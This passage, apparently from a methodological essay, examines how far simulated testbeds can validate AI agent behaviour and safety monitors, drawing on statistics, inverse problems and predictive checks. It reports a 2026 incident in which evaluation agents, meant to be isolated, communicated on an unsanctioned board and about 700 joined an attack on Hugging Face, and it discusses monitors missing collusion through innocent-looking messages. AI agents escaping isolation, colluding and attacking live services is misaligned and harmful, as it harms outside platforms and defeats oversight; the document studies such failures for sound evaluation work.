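| Rate | Fails | Usually fails |

Even an existence proof that an agent can fail is weak evidence if the agent failed only because the scenario was absurd, or if the situation could never arise. A claim that the agent fails under particular conditions is more useful but takes more work to establish. Testers have to run the scenario many times, changing one feature at a time, for example by removing the deadline, to find out which features matter, and then check whether those features occur in deployment. A test without any failures shows only that the agent coped with the situations the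 generator produced, not that it is safe.

The same differences appear in other sciences. *Simulated Data in Empirical Science* (Lehtinen and Raerinne, 2023) argues that simulated data can imitate one real system, a range of systems, part of the process that produces real data, or an existing dataset. How accurate the imitation has to be depends on what researchers want to show.

One of Lehtinen and Raerinne's cases comes from a dispute about climate models. Sceptics had used a statistical test to claim that the models' temperature predictions disagreed with satellite data. In 2008 Benjamin Santer and colleagues applied the same test to simulated data built to contain no disagreement, and it still reported one. The simulation had to match only some of the statistical properties of real temperatures, because a single clear false alarm under reasonable conditions was enough to discredit the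 test. Lehtinen and Raerinne point out that showing that a tool works requires a more accurate simulation than showing that it fails.

Lehtinen and Raerinne also describe how the ecologist Atte Moilanen compared methods for estimating how species spread between patches of habitat. Moilanen simulated species and landscapes with many different properties, because a method that did well on only one kind might fail on others. They warn that good performance may be an illusion if the simulated cases are not diverse enough. A monitor that catches a thousand simulated thefts is open to the same objection if one generator produced them all.

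A simulation must match reality most closely when it is used to estimate rates. Florenz Plassmann and Nicolaus Tideman wanted to know how often different voting rules lead to paradoxical results. Such results are rare, and there were records of only a few thousand real elections, so they simulated a million. They could trust the frequencies they found only because they had first adjusted the simulation until its votes had the same distribution as the real ones. Testers of AI agents rarely have even a few thousand real cases of misconduct to adjust a simulation to.

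### Checking simulated failures outside the simulator

Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to find out whether simulated agent failures were realistic. Their paper, *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*, presented ToolEmu, in which GPT-4 simulated the tools an agent used. It read a description of a tool, such as a banking program, and made up the tool's replies to the agent. The researchers wrote 144 test cases involving 36 sets of tools, and another language model looked for failures in the results. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures it found would be real failures outside the simulator.

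So nearly a third of the alarms were false, and the reviewers were reading records of simulated events rather than real ones. As a stricter check, the researchers tried to reproduce seven serious failures from a simulated computer terminal on a real one, and succeeded with six. This is good evidence that a simulation can show that a failure exists, at least where the tool is as well documented as a terminal. The reviewers looked only at failures the simulator produced, so the 68.8% gives no information about those it never produced.

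In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues tested whether simulation results held for a real self-driving car. They simulated a car meeting a pedestrian, varied the details, and then staged a selection of the cases on a test track. On the track, 62.5% of the cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe, and 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe.

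These numbers come from a small set of track runs, but they show how easily a good simulator can give a wrong rate. Suppose the same percentages held for a simulator that classified 2% of all cases as unsafe. The true unsafe rate would be 0.02 × 62.5% + 0.98 × 6.7%, or about 7.8%. More than four fifths of the truly unsafe cases would be ones the simulator had classified as safe, because it classified so many more cases that way. Testers who took only the simulated failures to the track would never find these.

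Later researchers tried to narrow the gap. *Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023) ran the same driving software in two simulators built with different technology. Together, the simulators predicted failures in a detailed digital replica of a small physical car better than either did alone. For AI agents, *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) replaced simulated tools with working web browsers, command lines, file systems and messaging programs in more than 350 tasks, so when an agent deleted a file, the file was really gone. The tested models behaved unsafely in 51.2% to 72.7% of the tasks where safety was at stake. Those figures come from hand-built tasks and older models, so they don't show how often deployed agents behave unsafely.

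### Real components as external signals

A real component makes a test more informative only if it can return something that the designers had not already fixed. The real roulette wheel in Beisbart and Norton's example adds no knowledge because the simulation uses it only for numbers with a known distribution. A real command line can add knowledge because it shows whether an agent's exploit works, which the designers and the generator may not have predicted.

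Such an external signal covers only the part of the test that is real. A working file system can show that an agent's command erased the backups, but not whether, or how often, a real user would have asked for that command. If a language model still plays the user, conclusions about users remain as doubtful as before.

Live services, which other people run and use, can produce results no designer would have thought to include. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

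Nobody had scripted the joint attack. A simulator that models agents as isolated, because its designers believe they are, has no way for one agent's message to reach another, so it could have run for years without producing such an attack. In Morgan's terms, the incident was confounding because the designers could not trace it to anything they had deliberately put into the evaluation.

The incident is also unusually strong evidence that such attacks can happen, because both the agents and the service they attacked were real. It is much weaker evidence of how often they begin. Dividing 700 by 1,200 gives 58%, but the agents were in contact and could influence each other, so the incident is closer to a single case than to 1,200 independent trials.

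A conditional claim would have to specify what the agents were trying to achieve. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to want to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Agents that nobody is scoring might not have this motive. But companies may well score deployed agents too, for example by counting completed tasks or satisfied customers, and the incident alone cannot show whether such scoring would provoke similar behaviour.

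Live services also expose outsiders to the agents' actions, so a testbed that includes such services needs strict containment rules. A copy of Hugging Face simulated by a language model would have kept the attack harmless, but it would not have shown whether the agents could break into the real platform.

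## What do checks run inside a simulator prove?

Researchers run many checks entirely inside a simulator to avoid the risks of live services. Applied mathematicians were doing this long before AI agents existed, and they call the most tempting mistake the "inverse crime."

### The inverse crime

Solving an inverse problem means working backwards from measurements to whatever produced them, such as from echoes to the shape of a hidden object. This requires a forward model, which predicts the measurements that a given object would produce. Researchers can test a method without a real object by inventing one, computing its echoes and checking whether the method recovers its shape. They commit the "inverse crime" if they compute the echoes with the same forward model that the method uses, or nearly the same one.

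Colton and Kress, the mathematicians who coined the term in a 1992 textbook, objected that such a test is trivial. If the forward model is wrong about how sound scatters, the simulated echoes are wrong in the same way, so the method may still recover the shape. They wanted the data to come from a program with "no connection" to the method under test.

Wirgin (2004), in *The inverse crime*, replied that the test is not always trivial. In one example, it exposed a real weakness in a method for locating a flat mirror from a single reflected wave. Even with data from its own forward model, the method finds infinitely many possible positions, spaced half a wavelength apart. With a wavelength of 10 centimetres, it cannot distinguish a mirror at 20 centimetres from one at 25. Wirgin's remedy is to repeat the measurement at another frequency, because only the true position stays the same.

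Wirgin also argued against insisting on "no connection" because using unconnected models to generate and interpret the data introduces errors. Suppose the data follow the formula *p* + 0.5*p*², but the method assumes that they equal *p*. A true value of 0.4 then produces a reading of 0.48, so the method's answer is 20% too high. But if nature follows the longer formula, users of the method will get the same error, and a test on data generated with the method's own formula would not have revealed it.

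The inverse crime is a reasonable first step. *Spatiotemporal image reconstruction to enable high-frame-rate dynamic photoacoustic tomography* commits it on purpose to check that the algorithm was programmed correctly. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a review of a technique that makes images from electrical measurements, calls it a natural first test but then recommends an independent forward model, which should at least solve its equations on a much finer mesh (the grid of small cells used in the computation).

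A finer mesh may not be enough to avoid the inverse crime. *Asteroid models from generalised projections* (2020) warns that the crime leads to overconfident results and exaggerated detail, and that avoiding it also means changing the noise, the way the surface scatters light and the representation of the surface. By that standard, a recent test in *AdjointFlow* (2026) is fairly mild. It trained a method on data from a very accurate numerical scheme and tested it on data from less accurate ones, but kept the same equations. *Inferring laminar origins of MEG signals with optically pumped magnetometers (OPMs)*, a brain-imaging study, mostly used the same model to generate and analyse its data, but added a check with randomly displaced sensors and differently spaced sources in the brain.

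Shimron, Tamir and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit data crimes*, measured how much a related mistake inflates results in magnetic resonance imaging. A scanner records an image's spatial frequencies. To save time, it can record only some of them and leave an algorithm to fill in the rest. Researchers who develop such algorithms often download finished images, convert them back into frequencies and delete a portion. But many scanners have already enlarged those images by adding zeros around the recorded frequencies. The genuine data then lie in the centre, where the usual sampling patterns are densest. In one experiment, a nominal sampling rate of 17% kept 24% or 38% of the genuine data, depending on the pattern.

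Three kinds of algorithm had 26% to 42% less error when the researchers padded the scan data to twice its size. JPEG compression had a similar effect. At the default setting, one algorithm's error fell by 30% although its images looked no different. With stronger compression, the error kept falling while the images got visibly worse. The reference image had gone through the same compression, so the error measure did not reflect what the compression had removed. The judge in the permit-office testbed has a similar weakness, because its criteria come from the specification that produced the scenario.

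*Foam-like phantoms for comparing tomography algorithms* points out that the inverse crime can also make comparisons between algorithms misleading. So a developer who tests two monitors on scenarios from one generator can't assume that the one that does better in the test will also do better in deployment.

### Simulation-based inference

Inverse problems often have several plausible answers, because measurements are noisy and incomplete. Simulation-based inference is a way of estimating how probable each answer is. Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference*, explain it with a thrown ball. Someone has measured how far the ball travelled and wants to know the angle of the throw. A simulator can turn an angle into a distance, with some random wind and measurement error, and the researchers use it as follows:

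1. Draw an angle from the prior, which is the distribution of angles considered plausible before any measurement.
2. Simulate a throw at that angle and record the distance.
3. Repeat this many times (1,000 in the example) to get a collection of angles and distances.
4. Train a neural network to take a distance and return a probability distribution over angles. The training penalty is −log *q*(angle | distance), where *q* is the probability density that the network gives to the angle that produced the distance.

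The network's output approximates the posterior, which describes how plausible each angle is once the distance is known. For a throw of 13 metres, the posterior has two peaks because a low throw and a high throw can both land at that distance. The method needs only a simulator that runs forwards, not a formula for the probability of the data, so scientists can use it with very complicated simulators in astrophysics or neuroscience.

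But the network was trained only on simulated throws. If the real ball is heavier than the simulated one, the network will output the wrong angle without any warning.

### Calibration checks

A network can also be inaccurate on its own simulator, for instance because training was too short or the code has a bug. A calibration check tests whether probabilities or intervals are right as often as stated.

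*Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) uses a small model to show that one simulated case is not enough to tell correct inference code from faulty code. An unknown quantity *t* has a standard normal prior (mean 0, variance 1), and an instrument's reading *x* equals *t* plus independent normal noise with variance 1. The correct posterior is normal with mean *x*/2 and variance 1/2. Suppose *t* is 0 and the reading is 2.1. The correct posterior is centred on 1.05, about 1.5 standard deviations from the true value. Faulty code that sets both variances to 10 gives a posterior with the same centre but about three times the width, so the true value looks much less surprising and the faulty code seems better on this case alone.

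Talts and colleagues therefore propose simulation-based calibration, which repeats the exercise over the whole prior:

1. Draw a true value *t* from the prior.
2. Simulate a reading *x* from it.
3. Give *x* to the method, and take a number of random draws from the posterior it returns, say nine.
4. Rank the true value by counting how many of the nine draws are below it. The count can be anything from 0 to 9.
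5. Repeat all this, say 1,000 times, and test whether the ten possible ranks are equally common.

The test works because, among all simulated cases with a given *x*, the true values follow the correct posterior. If the method returns that posterior, the true value and the nine draws are ten independent draws from the same distribution, so the true value is equally likely to have any rank. Each rank should then occur about 100 times, and counts below about 75 or above 125 would rarely occur by chance.

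An uneven pattern of ranks suggests what is wrong with the method. If its posteriors are too narrow, the true value often falls above or below all nine draws, so the extreme ranks are too common. Posteriors that are too wide make the middle ranks too common, and draws that are systematically too high make the low ranks too common.

A coverage test is similar but uses intervals. In the example, the correct 90% interval is *x*/2 ± 1.16, and it should contain the true value in about 90% of simulated cases. Coverage tests can also check several unknown quantities at once. The ranks check one quantity at a time, so they can all look right even when the method gets the relationship between two quantities wrong.

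### Passing for the wrong reasons

A method can pass these checks without learning anything from the data. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (Dax, Heimel and Louppe, 2026) gives the example of a method that always returns the prior. In the instrument model, this method would ignore the reading and always answer that *t* is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The true values do come from that distribution, so the ranks are uniform and the 90% interval, 0 ± 1.64, contains the true value 90% of the time. Errors can also cancel, so a method that is too high for some readings and too low for others may look fine on average. For this reason, some researchers run checks on particular observations, which take more computation.

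Measuring accuracy as well as calibration would expose the method that returns the prior. The other limit is more serious, because no real observation enters the check at any point. Suppose the real instrument adds 2 to every reading and the simulator does not. The method still computes *x*/2, so its estimates are now 1 too high on average. Its error has mean 1 and variance 1/2, and the interval contains the true value only if the error is between −1.16 and 1.16. With Φ for the standard normal distribution function, the probability of that is

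Φ((1.16 − 1)/0.707) − Φ((−1.16 − 1)/0.707) ≈ 0.59.

| | Correct posterior for the simulator | Method that returns the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the 90% interval | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Coverage in the simulator | 90% | 90% |
| Coverage with the real instrument | 59% | 90% |
| Mean squared error in the simulator | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Mean squared error with the real instrument | 1.5 | 1.0 |

With the faulty instrument, it would be better to ignore the readings. But the first method still passes the calibration check when the check is rerun, because the check takes its readings from the simulator.

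Taking more readings makes the problem worse. If the instrument measures the same object ten times, the posterior narrows around a value almost 2 too high, and the 90% interval almost never contains the true value. Kelly, Warne and colleagues (2025) describe the general rule in *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification*. As data accumulate, standard Bayesian inference usually settles on the parameter value that brings the model closest to reality, even if no value brings it very close.

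Talts and colleagues present simulation-based calibration only as a check on the computation, so none of this is a flaw in the method. Ward, Cannon and colleagues (2022) likewise note in *Robust Neural Posterior Estimation and Statistical Model Criticism* that such checks test the inference procedure, not the simulator. Testing the simulator requires real data. A predictive check, for example, uses a chosen summary to compare real data with data simulated from the model.

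### Detecting a simulation gap

A simulation gap, which statisticians call model misspecification, is a difference between what a simulator produces and what the world produces. Deistler and colleagues recommend first checking whether the real observation lies within the range of the simulated ones. In the instrument example, simulated and real readings both have a standard deviation of 1.41, but the simulated mean is 0 and the real mean is 2. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the gap 29% of the time from one reading, and 99% of the time from the average of ten readings, each of a different object.

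Complex data need a more general measure. Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, have a network compress each dataset into a short list of summary numbers. They then compare the summaries of simulated datasets, *s*, with those of real ones, *r*, using a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = E[*k*(*s*, *s*′)] + E[*k*(*r*, *r*′)] − 2E[*k*(*s*, *r*)].

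Here *k* measures how similar two summaries are, and E is an average over pairs. The distance is zero if the two sets of summaries have the same distribution, and grows as the distributions become more different. Further simulations show how large the distance gets by chance, which gives a threshold for raising an alarm.

One of their experiments used a model of reaction times in simple decisions. They replaced 10% of the simulated reaction times with fast guesses, like those of inattentive people, or with very slow responses, like those of people whose minds had wandered.

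| Contamination | Median error of the network's posterior | Distance score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Fast guesses | 2.66 | 2.68 |
| Slow responses | 0.55 | 1.18 |
| Both | 1.90 | 2.33 |

The distance score rose and fell with the error, so it was a useful warning. But Schmitt and colleagues measured the error against a slower, more reliable calculation based on the same uncontaminated model. Their figures therefore measure how badly the network handled unfamiliar data and do not include the harm done by using the wrong model.

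The amount of real data also matters. For a model of the early COVID-19 epidemic in Germany, Schmitt and colleagues built three alternative versions, each missing one part of the original. Given one simulated epidemic from an alternative, the test detected the difference between 63% and 99.8% of the time, depending on the missing part. Given five, it almost always did. They then applied the test to Germany's real figures, found nothing unusual and concluded that the model was well specified. That conclusion seems too strong, because Germany had only one epidemic to test, and with so little data the test fails to detect the hardest of the three missing parts more than a third of the time.

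Even unlimited data cannot reveal a difference that the summary discards. Schmitt and colleagues showed this with networks that estimated two averages, a task for which two summary numbers are enough. A network with two summary numbers detected a wrong prior, but not the wrong amount of variation in the data or contamination with a different kind of noise. A network with four detected all three, but it also made larger errors when they were present. In the instrument example, the standard deviation of the readings is 1.41 with or without the added 2, so a check of the standard deviation alone would miss the fault.

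Some gaps cannot be detected from the readings alone. Suppose someone has wired the instrument backwards, so that it reports −*t* plus noise. Since *t* is as likely to be negative as positive, the readings have exactly the distribution that the simulator predicts, and no comparison of readings can reveal the problem. But the 90% interval contains the true value only about 54% of the time. To detect the fault, someone needs a case where they know *t* by other means, such as a reference weight for a scale.

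An alarm also may not show what is wrong. If the instrument works but real objects have an average *t* of 2 instead of 0, the readings look the same as if the average were 0 and the instrument added 2. The estimates are on average 1 too low in the first case and 1 too high in the second, so a user who guesses the wrong cause will correct them in the wrong direction.

Testing the simulator against specific alternatives can help identify the cause. Anau Montel, Alvey and Weniger (2024), in *Tests for model misspecification in simulation-based inference*, create many distorted versions of a simulator and train networks to tell whether the data fit a distorted version better than the original. Running many tests produces false alarms by chance, and among 100 independent tests with a 5% false-alarm rate, at least one is almost certain. They therefore compare the most extreme result from the real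 data with the most extreme results from simulated data. They applied the method to GW150914, the first gravitational wave physicists detected.

Their motto is "if you can simulate it, you can test for it". The method's main limitation is that it has no specific test for a distortion nobody thought of. Combining many small tests can reveal a more general misfit, but this is less sensitive to any single distortion.

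### Inference that tolerates a gap

Every simulator is wrong to some extent, so some researchers look for methods that remain useful anyway. Ward and colleagues assume that each summary number contains either a tiny error or a potentially large one, and they start by treating the two as equally likely. Their method then uses the real data to infer which summaries the simulator can't reproduce, and relies less on those.

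*Robust Simulation Based Inference* (Tomaselli, Ventura and Wasserman, 2025) looks for the parameter value that brings the model closest to the real distribution, without assuming that any value makes the model true. The method splits the data in two and uses the first half to find a value that fits well. It then uses the second half to test whether each other candidate fits worse than that value, and keeps the candidates that the test does not reject. The closest value fits no worse than any other, so it should be kept in about 95% of cases if the test has a 5% error rate.

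In one experiment, researchers fitted a bell curve to data from a distorted one and repeated this 50 times. Standard 95% intervals contained the closest value, the one that brings the fitted curve nearest to the distorted one, between 0% and 16% of the time, depending on the measure of closeness. The robust intervals contained it 98% to 100% of the time, but were about 6 to 11 times as wide. The comparison is a little unfair to the standard method, which aims at the closest value by a different measure from those used in the comparison.

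The guarantee also concerns the closest value, which may not be the quantity we want to know. If the faulty instrument measures one object many times, the simulator fits the readings perfectly with a value of *t* + 2. The robust interval would be centred near *t* + 2, and nothing in the readings would reveal the error.

Tomaselli and colleagues also offer a test of whether any parameter value makes a model fit the data. How well it detects a wrong model depends on how it measures the distance between distributions. They tested a model that assumed a bell curve on data generated from a distribution with more extreme values. The test rejected the model in all 50 trials when it used the Wasserstein distance, which takes into account how far apart values are. It failed to reject the model in 8 trials when it used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

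### From instruments to monitors

A monitor also works backwards, inferring from a record of an agent's activity whether the agent did something harmful. Testing it on scenarios from a generator built on the same assumptions is a kind of inverse crime and has the same legitimate use. If the monitor misses thefts that fit its own definition of theft, something is broken, perhaps its instructions or the code that reads the record. If it catches them, those parts probably work, but the definition could still be wrong.

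The warning about finer meshes also applies to rewording a scenario or renaming its tools, because neither changes the assumptions about harm. Testers would learn more by changing something the generator treats as fixed, as the brain-imaging study did. For example, they could have a tool report an error several steps late, or have a user withdraw permission halfway through a task.

Calibration checks also apply to monitors that state a probability of harm. About 90% of the records that a monitor rates 90% likely to be harmful should be harmful. But if half of the generated scenarios are harmful, a monitor that always answers "50%" is perfectly calibrated and useless, like the method that returns the prior.

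A monitor that passes these checks can still be badly calibrated in deployment. Suppose harm occurs in half of the generated scenarios but in only 1 of 1,000 real tasks. In the test, a record rated 90% likely to involve harm is nine times as likely to come from a harmful case as from a harmless one. In deployment, the odds for the same record are 9 to 999, so the right rating would be about 0.9%. This assumes that harmful and harmless records each look the same in deployment as in the test, and if they don't, the right rating could be almost anything.

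Distance scores can compare generated records with real ones without anyone labelling the real ones first, but they are likely to be more informative about ordinary activity than about misconduct. If 1 real record in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 10,000 contains about ten harmful records, and a score averaged over the whole sample would hardly change if the generator never produced records like those ten. Scores also depend on how the records are summarized. If two agents collude through messages that look innocent one by one, summarizing each agent's record separately discards the evidence. Even if generated records looked exactly like real ones, the judge could have labelled many of them wrongly.

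Simulation-based calibration itself is harder to transfer, because it needs a true value drawn from a stated prior before the simulation runs. In a testbed with a real agent, the judge determines whether the agent misbehaved only after the run, so comparing the monitor's verdicts with the judge's only measures how well they agree.

Developers can supply part of a prior by fixing the share of each kind of scenario. Jia and colleagues gave every kind of risk the same share, which makes the risks easier to compare but doesn't estimate how often each one occurs in deployment.

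A likelihood, meaning the probability of each possible record given what the agent did, is harder still to specify. A language model assigns probabilities to the text it writes, but these describe what the model tends to write, not what real agents tend to do. For the instrument, testers can calculate that a reading of 2.1 should give a posterior with mean 1.05 and variance 1/2. They can seldom do a comparable calculation for an agent's record, even if they accept all of the generator's assumptions, so they usually cannot say how confident the monitor should have been.

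## How can a simulator be checked against real data without using the data twice?

A predictive check brings real observations into the comparison, which calibration checks inside a simulator never do. It also needs no formula for the probability of a record. The tester only has to be able to run the simulator, so the method suits scenario generators. Dutta and Moran (2026), in *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling*, list three parts: a source of simulated datasets, a summary that turns a whole dataset into one number, and a real dataset. Writing *T* for the summary, the tester simulates many datasets of the same size as the real one and calculates

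p-value = P(*T*(simulated) ≥ *T*(real)).

A p-value near 0 or 1 means the simulator rarely produces data like the real data in this respect. A value in between means the real dataset is ordinary among the simulated ones in this respect.

Suppose a simulator has to reproduce how many minutes users wait before they complain about a slow agent. It draws each wait from a normal distribution with an unknown mean θ and a standard deviation of 1 minute, and the developers have the waits of 100 real users. They have to decide which values of θ to use before they can simulate any waits.

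### Prior and posterior checks

In *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980), the statistician George Box proposed drawing θ from the prior, which is called a prior predictive check. Box counted the prior as part of the model, so real data can discredit the prior along with the rest of the model.

Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, applied the idea to a textbook example with ten observations. The average and the variance both agreed with the prior. The textbook printed only those two numbers, so Bailey and Box could not examine the individual observations or test the assumption of a normal distribution.

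Rubin (1984), in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, and Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, developed the posterior predictive check, which draws θ from the posterior instead. With *y* for the real data, *y*′ for a simulated dataset and π(θ | *y*) for the posterior,

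p-value = ∫ P(*T*(*y*′) ≥ *T*(*y*) | θ) π(θ | *y*) dθ.

The prior and posterior checks can give opposite results. Gelman and colleagues consider 100 observations from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a prior that allows the mean to be anywhere from −100,000 to 100,000. The observations average 5.1, and the summary used in both checks, the largest absolute value, is 8.1. In the posterior check, 15% of simulated datasets have a larger one, so 8.1 is unremarkable. In the prior check, most simulated means are tens of thousands above or below zero, and fewer than 1 dataset in 10,000 has a largest absolute value as low as 8.1. The prior check therefore rejects the model because of its prior, even though that prior hardly affects the estimate of the mean.

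If the developers fixed the generator's settings before looking at any real records, there is nothing to update, and the prior check is the natural one. If they adjusted the generator to resemble real records, comparing it with those records is like a posterior check, and they can easily fool themselves.

### Double use of the data

For the same 100 waits, with a flat prior that favours no value of θ, the posterior for θ is normal with mean *ȳ*, the average of the real waits, and variance 1/100. The average of a simulated dataset varies around θ with a further variance of 1/100, so it is normal with mean *ȳ* and variance 2/100. Exactly half of the simulated averages are above *ȳ*, so the p-value is 0.5.

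The developers used the real data to set the simulator's average to the data's average, *ȳ*, and then used the same data to check that the two averages matched, so the check could not fail. Its result is 0.5 whether real users wait five minutes or five hundred, and whatever the shape of the distribution.

*Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism* (Moran, Blei and Ranganath, 2019) shows that an ordinary normal prior leads to nearly the same result. As the dataset grows, the p-value tends to 0.5 even if the real data follow a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values so often that it has no mean.

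Their remedy is to fit the model to one part of the data and check it on the other. Suppose the developers use 50 users to estimate θ and get an average of *ȳ*₁, while the 50 held-out users average *ȳ*₂. The average of 50 simulated waits is then normal with mean *ȳ*₁ and variance 2/50, which is a standard deviation of 0.2, so

p-value = 1 − Φ((*ȳ*₂ − *ȳ*₁)/0.2).

If the simulator is right, the difference between the two real averages also has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An alarm that goes off when these averages differ by more than 0.39 minutes would then give a false alarm 5% of the time. If the data were Cauchy with scale 1, it would go off 88% of the time. With 10,000 users instead of 100, the corresponding alarm would go off 99% of the time on such data.

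### The choice of summary

Holding out data doesn't help if the summary is insensitive to the fault. Suppose real waits have a standard deviation of 1 minute, but nobody complains in the first four minutes, most people do soon afterwards, and a few hold out much longer. Averages of 50 such waits are still close to normal, so the holdout check on the average flags the simulator only about 5% of the time, as it would a perfect simulator.

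Skewness, which measures how lopsided a distribution is, would reveal the problem. In samples of 100 from a normal distribution, it is between about −0.47 and 0.47 in 95% of cases. If the waits after the fourth minute follow an exponential distribution, the true skewness is 2, and samples of 100 usually give more than 1. This check doesn't need held-out data, because fitting θ cannot hide the fault. Changing θ moves every wait by the same amount, which doesn't change the skewness.

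Li and Huggins (2022), in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*, prove that a holdout check on the average can detect a simulator with too little variation but not one with too much. If the simulator assumes a standard deviation of 1 minute, the check flags it 33% of the time when the real value is 2 minutes, but only about once in 10,000 times when the real value is half a minute. Adding more users would not change either rate.

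### Other remedies and what they cost

*Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values* (Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk, 2005) keeps the posterior check and recalibrates its result. The analyst simulates many datasets from the prior, runs the whole check on each, and finds where the p-value from the real data ranks among those from the simulated datasets. Using this rank as the p-value gives the right false-alarm rate, but the analyst has to refit the model for every simulated dataset, which Li and Huggins consider prohibitive in general.

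Recalibration also does not restore the power to detect a bad model. In the example with a flat prior, every dataset gives a p-value of 0.5, so ranking these values cannot distinguish a good simulator from a bad one. Moran and colleagues found the same problem in a regression with 50 observations and 100 coefficients. They loosened the prior until the model badly overfitted the data. The model still passed the posterior check and two recalibrated versions of it, but failed the holdout check.

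Recalibrating a p-value can work if the p-value is still slightly sensitive to the misfit. Gelman (2013), in *Two simple examples for understanding posterior p-values*, imagines checking the skewness of 1,000 values when only ten were observed and the model filled in the other 990. The p-value stays near 0.5 even if the ten are clearly skewed, because the model produced nearly all the values on both sides of the comparison. A recalibrated value would reveal the problem, since it compares the result with others that also rest mostly on model-generated values. Checking the ten real values alone would be simpler.

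Holdout checks take little compute, but they leave less data for both fitting and checking, and the result depends on how the data are split. Li and Huggins call the same method a single split check and add a divided version for large datasets. They divide the data into groups, run a holdout check within each and test whether the resulting p-values are evenly spread between 0 and 1. By their rule of thumb, 10,000 records would make 91 groups of about 110. The divided version can detect a simulator that produces too much variation, because the p-values then cluster near the middle of that range.

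In one of their experiments, the model assumed a variance equal to the mean, which was 2, but the true variance was 402. With the average as the summary, the posterior check almost never detected the fault. The single split check detected it about 90% of the time regardless of dataset size, and the divided check's detection rate approached 100% as the data grew.

In a leave-one-out check, the analyst fits the model to all records but one, notes where the omitted record falls in the predicted distribution, and repeats this for every record. Analysts can often approximate these fits by reweighting a single fit. Each fit uses nearly all the data, but the fits therefore share most of their records, so their results are not independent. Tesso and Vehtari (2026) show in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* that standard tests, which assume independence, reject too rarely, and they propose tests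 that account for this dependence.

Dutta and Moran study generative models that turn random codes into data. Developers usually fit such a model on the assumption that the codes follow a bell curve, but the codes of real data may form clusters. Many developers now estimate the distribution of real codes in a second step and generate data from that estimate. The aggregated check tests this whole procedure with three separate sets of real data: one to fit the model, one to estimate the distribution of codes, and one for the comparison.

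In a test with two clusters of codes, data generated from the bell curve almost always failed the check, while data generated from the estimated distribution passed about as often as a correct model would. However, the summary was only an overall average. The third set must also be small compared with the second, or the check will detect chance errors in the second. Dutta and Moran used 5,000 records for each of the first two sets and 1,000 for the third.

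| Check | Real data used for fitting | Real data used for comparison | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | None | All | Very sensitive to the prior |
| Posterior | All | The same data | Cannot fail if fitting fixes the summary |
| Recalibrated posterior | All | The same data | Many refits, and power may still be missing |
| Holdout (single split) | One part | The other part | Less data for each step |
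| Divided split | Part of each group | The rest of each group | Needs a large dataset |
| Leave-one-out | All but one record | Each record in turn | Results are not independent |
| Aggregated | Two separate sets | A third set | Needs a three-way split |

### In defence of the uncalibrated check

Gelman argues that a p-value that stays near 0.5 can be the right answer. Suppose the prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 100, and the only observation is 500, with a standard error of 1. The posterior p-value is 0.486, while the recalibrated one is about 3 in 10 million because 500 is five standard deviations from the prior mean. Yet the model estimates θ well, at 499.95. With a prior standard deviation of 5,000, the estimate would hardly change, but the recalibrated p-value would rise to 0.46. The recalibrated p-value therefore depends heavily on the prior, even though the prior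 makes almost no difference to the predictions here.

Gelman assumes that all models are false and could be rejected with enough data. If a false model's predictions still fit, "we do not want our test to reject". A p-value of 0.4 can then be read directly as a 40% chance, according to the model, that a repeat of the study would give a higher summary. Gelman (2014), in *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*, traces the dispute to different views of whether p-values are for rejecting models at a set rate or for exploring where they fit badly.

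A testbed developer who wants to improve a generator can plot a dozen summaries of real and generated records and work on the worst mismatch. Whether the p-values are calibrated matters little for this purpose. Someone deciding whether to rely on the testbed needs a check that a bad generator would probably fail, and should insist on held-out data.

### Predictive checks on a testbed

In a testbed, the scenario generator produces the simulated datasets, and the real dataset is a set of deployment transcripts. The developers must not have used these transcripts to write prompts, pick examples or adjust the generator. The language model behind the generator may also have seen published transcripts in training, so recent private ones are safer.

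Which transcripts to hold out depends on what the tester wants to know, as Li and Huggins point out for grouped data and time series. If 1,000 transcripts come from 20 companies, holding out a random 200 tests whether the generator can imitate those companies, while holding out four whole companies tests whether it can imitate new ones. Holding out the latest month comes closest to testing whether the generator can imitate how agents will be used next month.

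Some summary statistics, such as transcript length or the number of tool errors, come directly from the logs. Suppose 28 of 200 held-out transcripts contain a tool error, but only 6% of the generator's transcripts do. Generated sets of 200 would average 12 transcripts with an error and rarely have more than 20, so the simulated tools are too reliable.

User impatience is harder to check because a person or a model has to rate it. If the language model that wrote the simulated users also rates the real ones, its standard for impatience affects both sides of the comparison. A problem like the one in Gelman's example of the 990 filled-in values arises when developers replace private passages in real transcripts with generated text. This makes the real set look more like the simulated one, so the check is less likely to fail.

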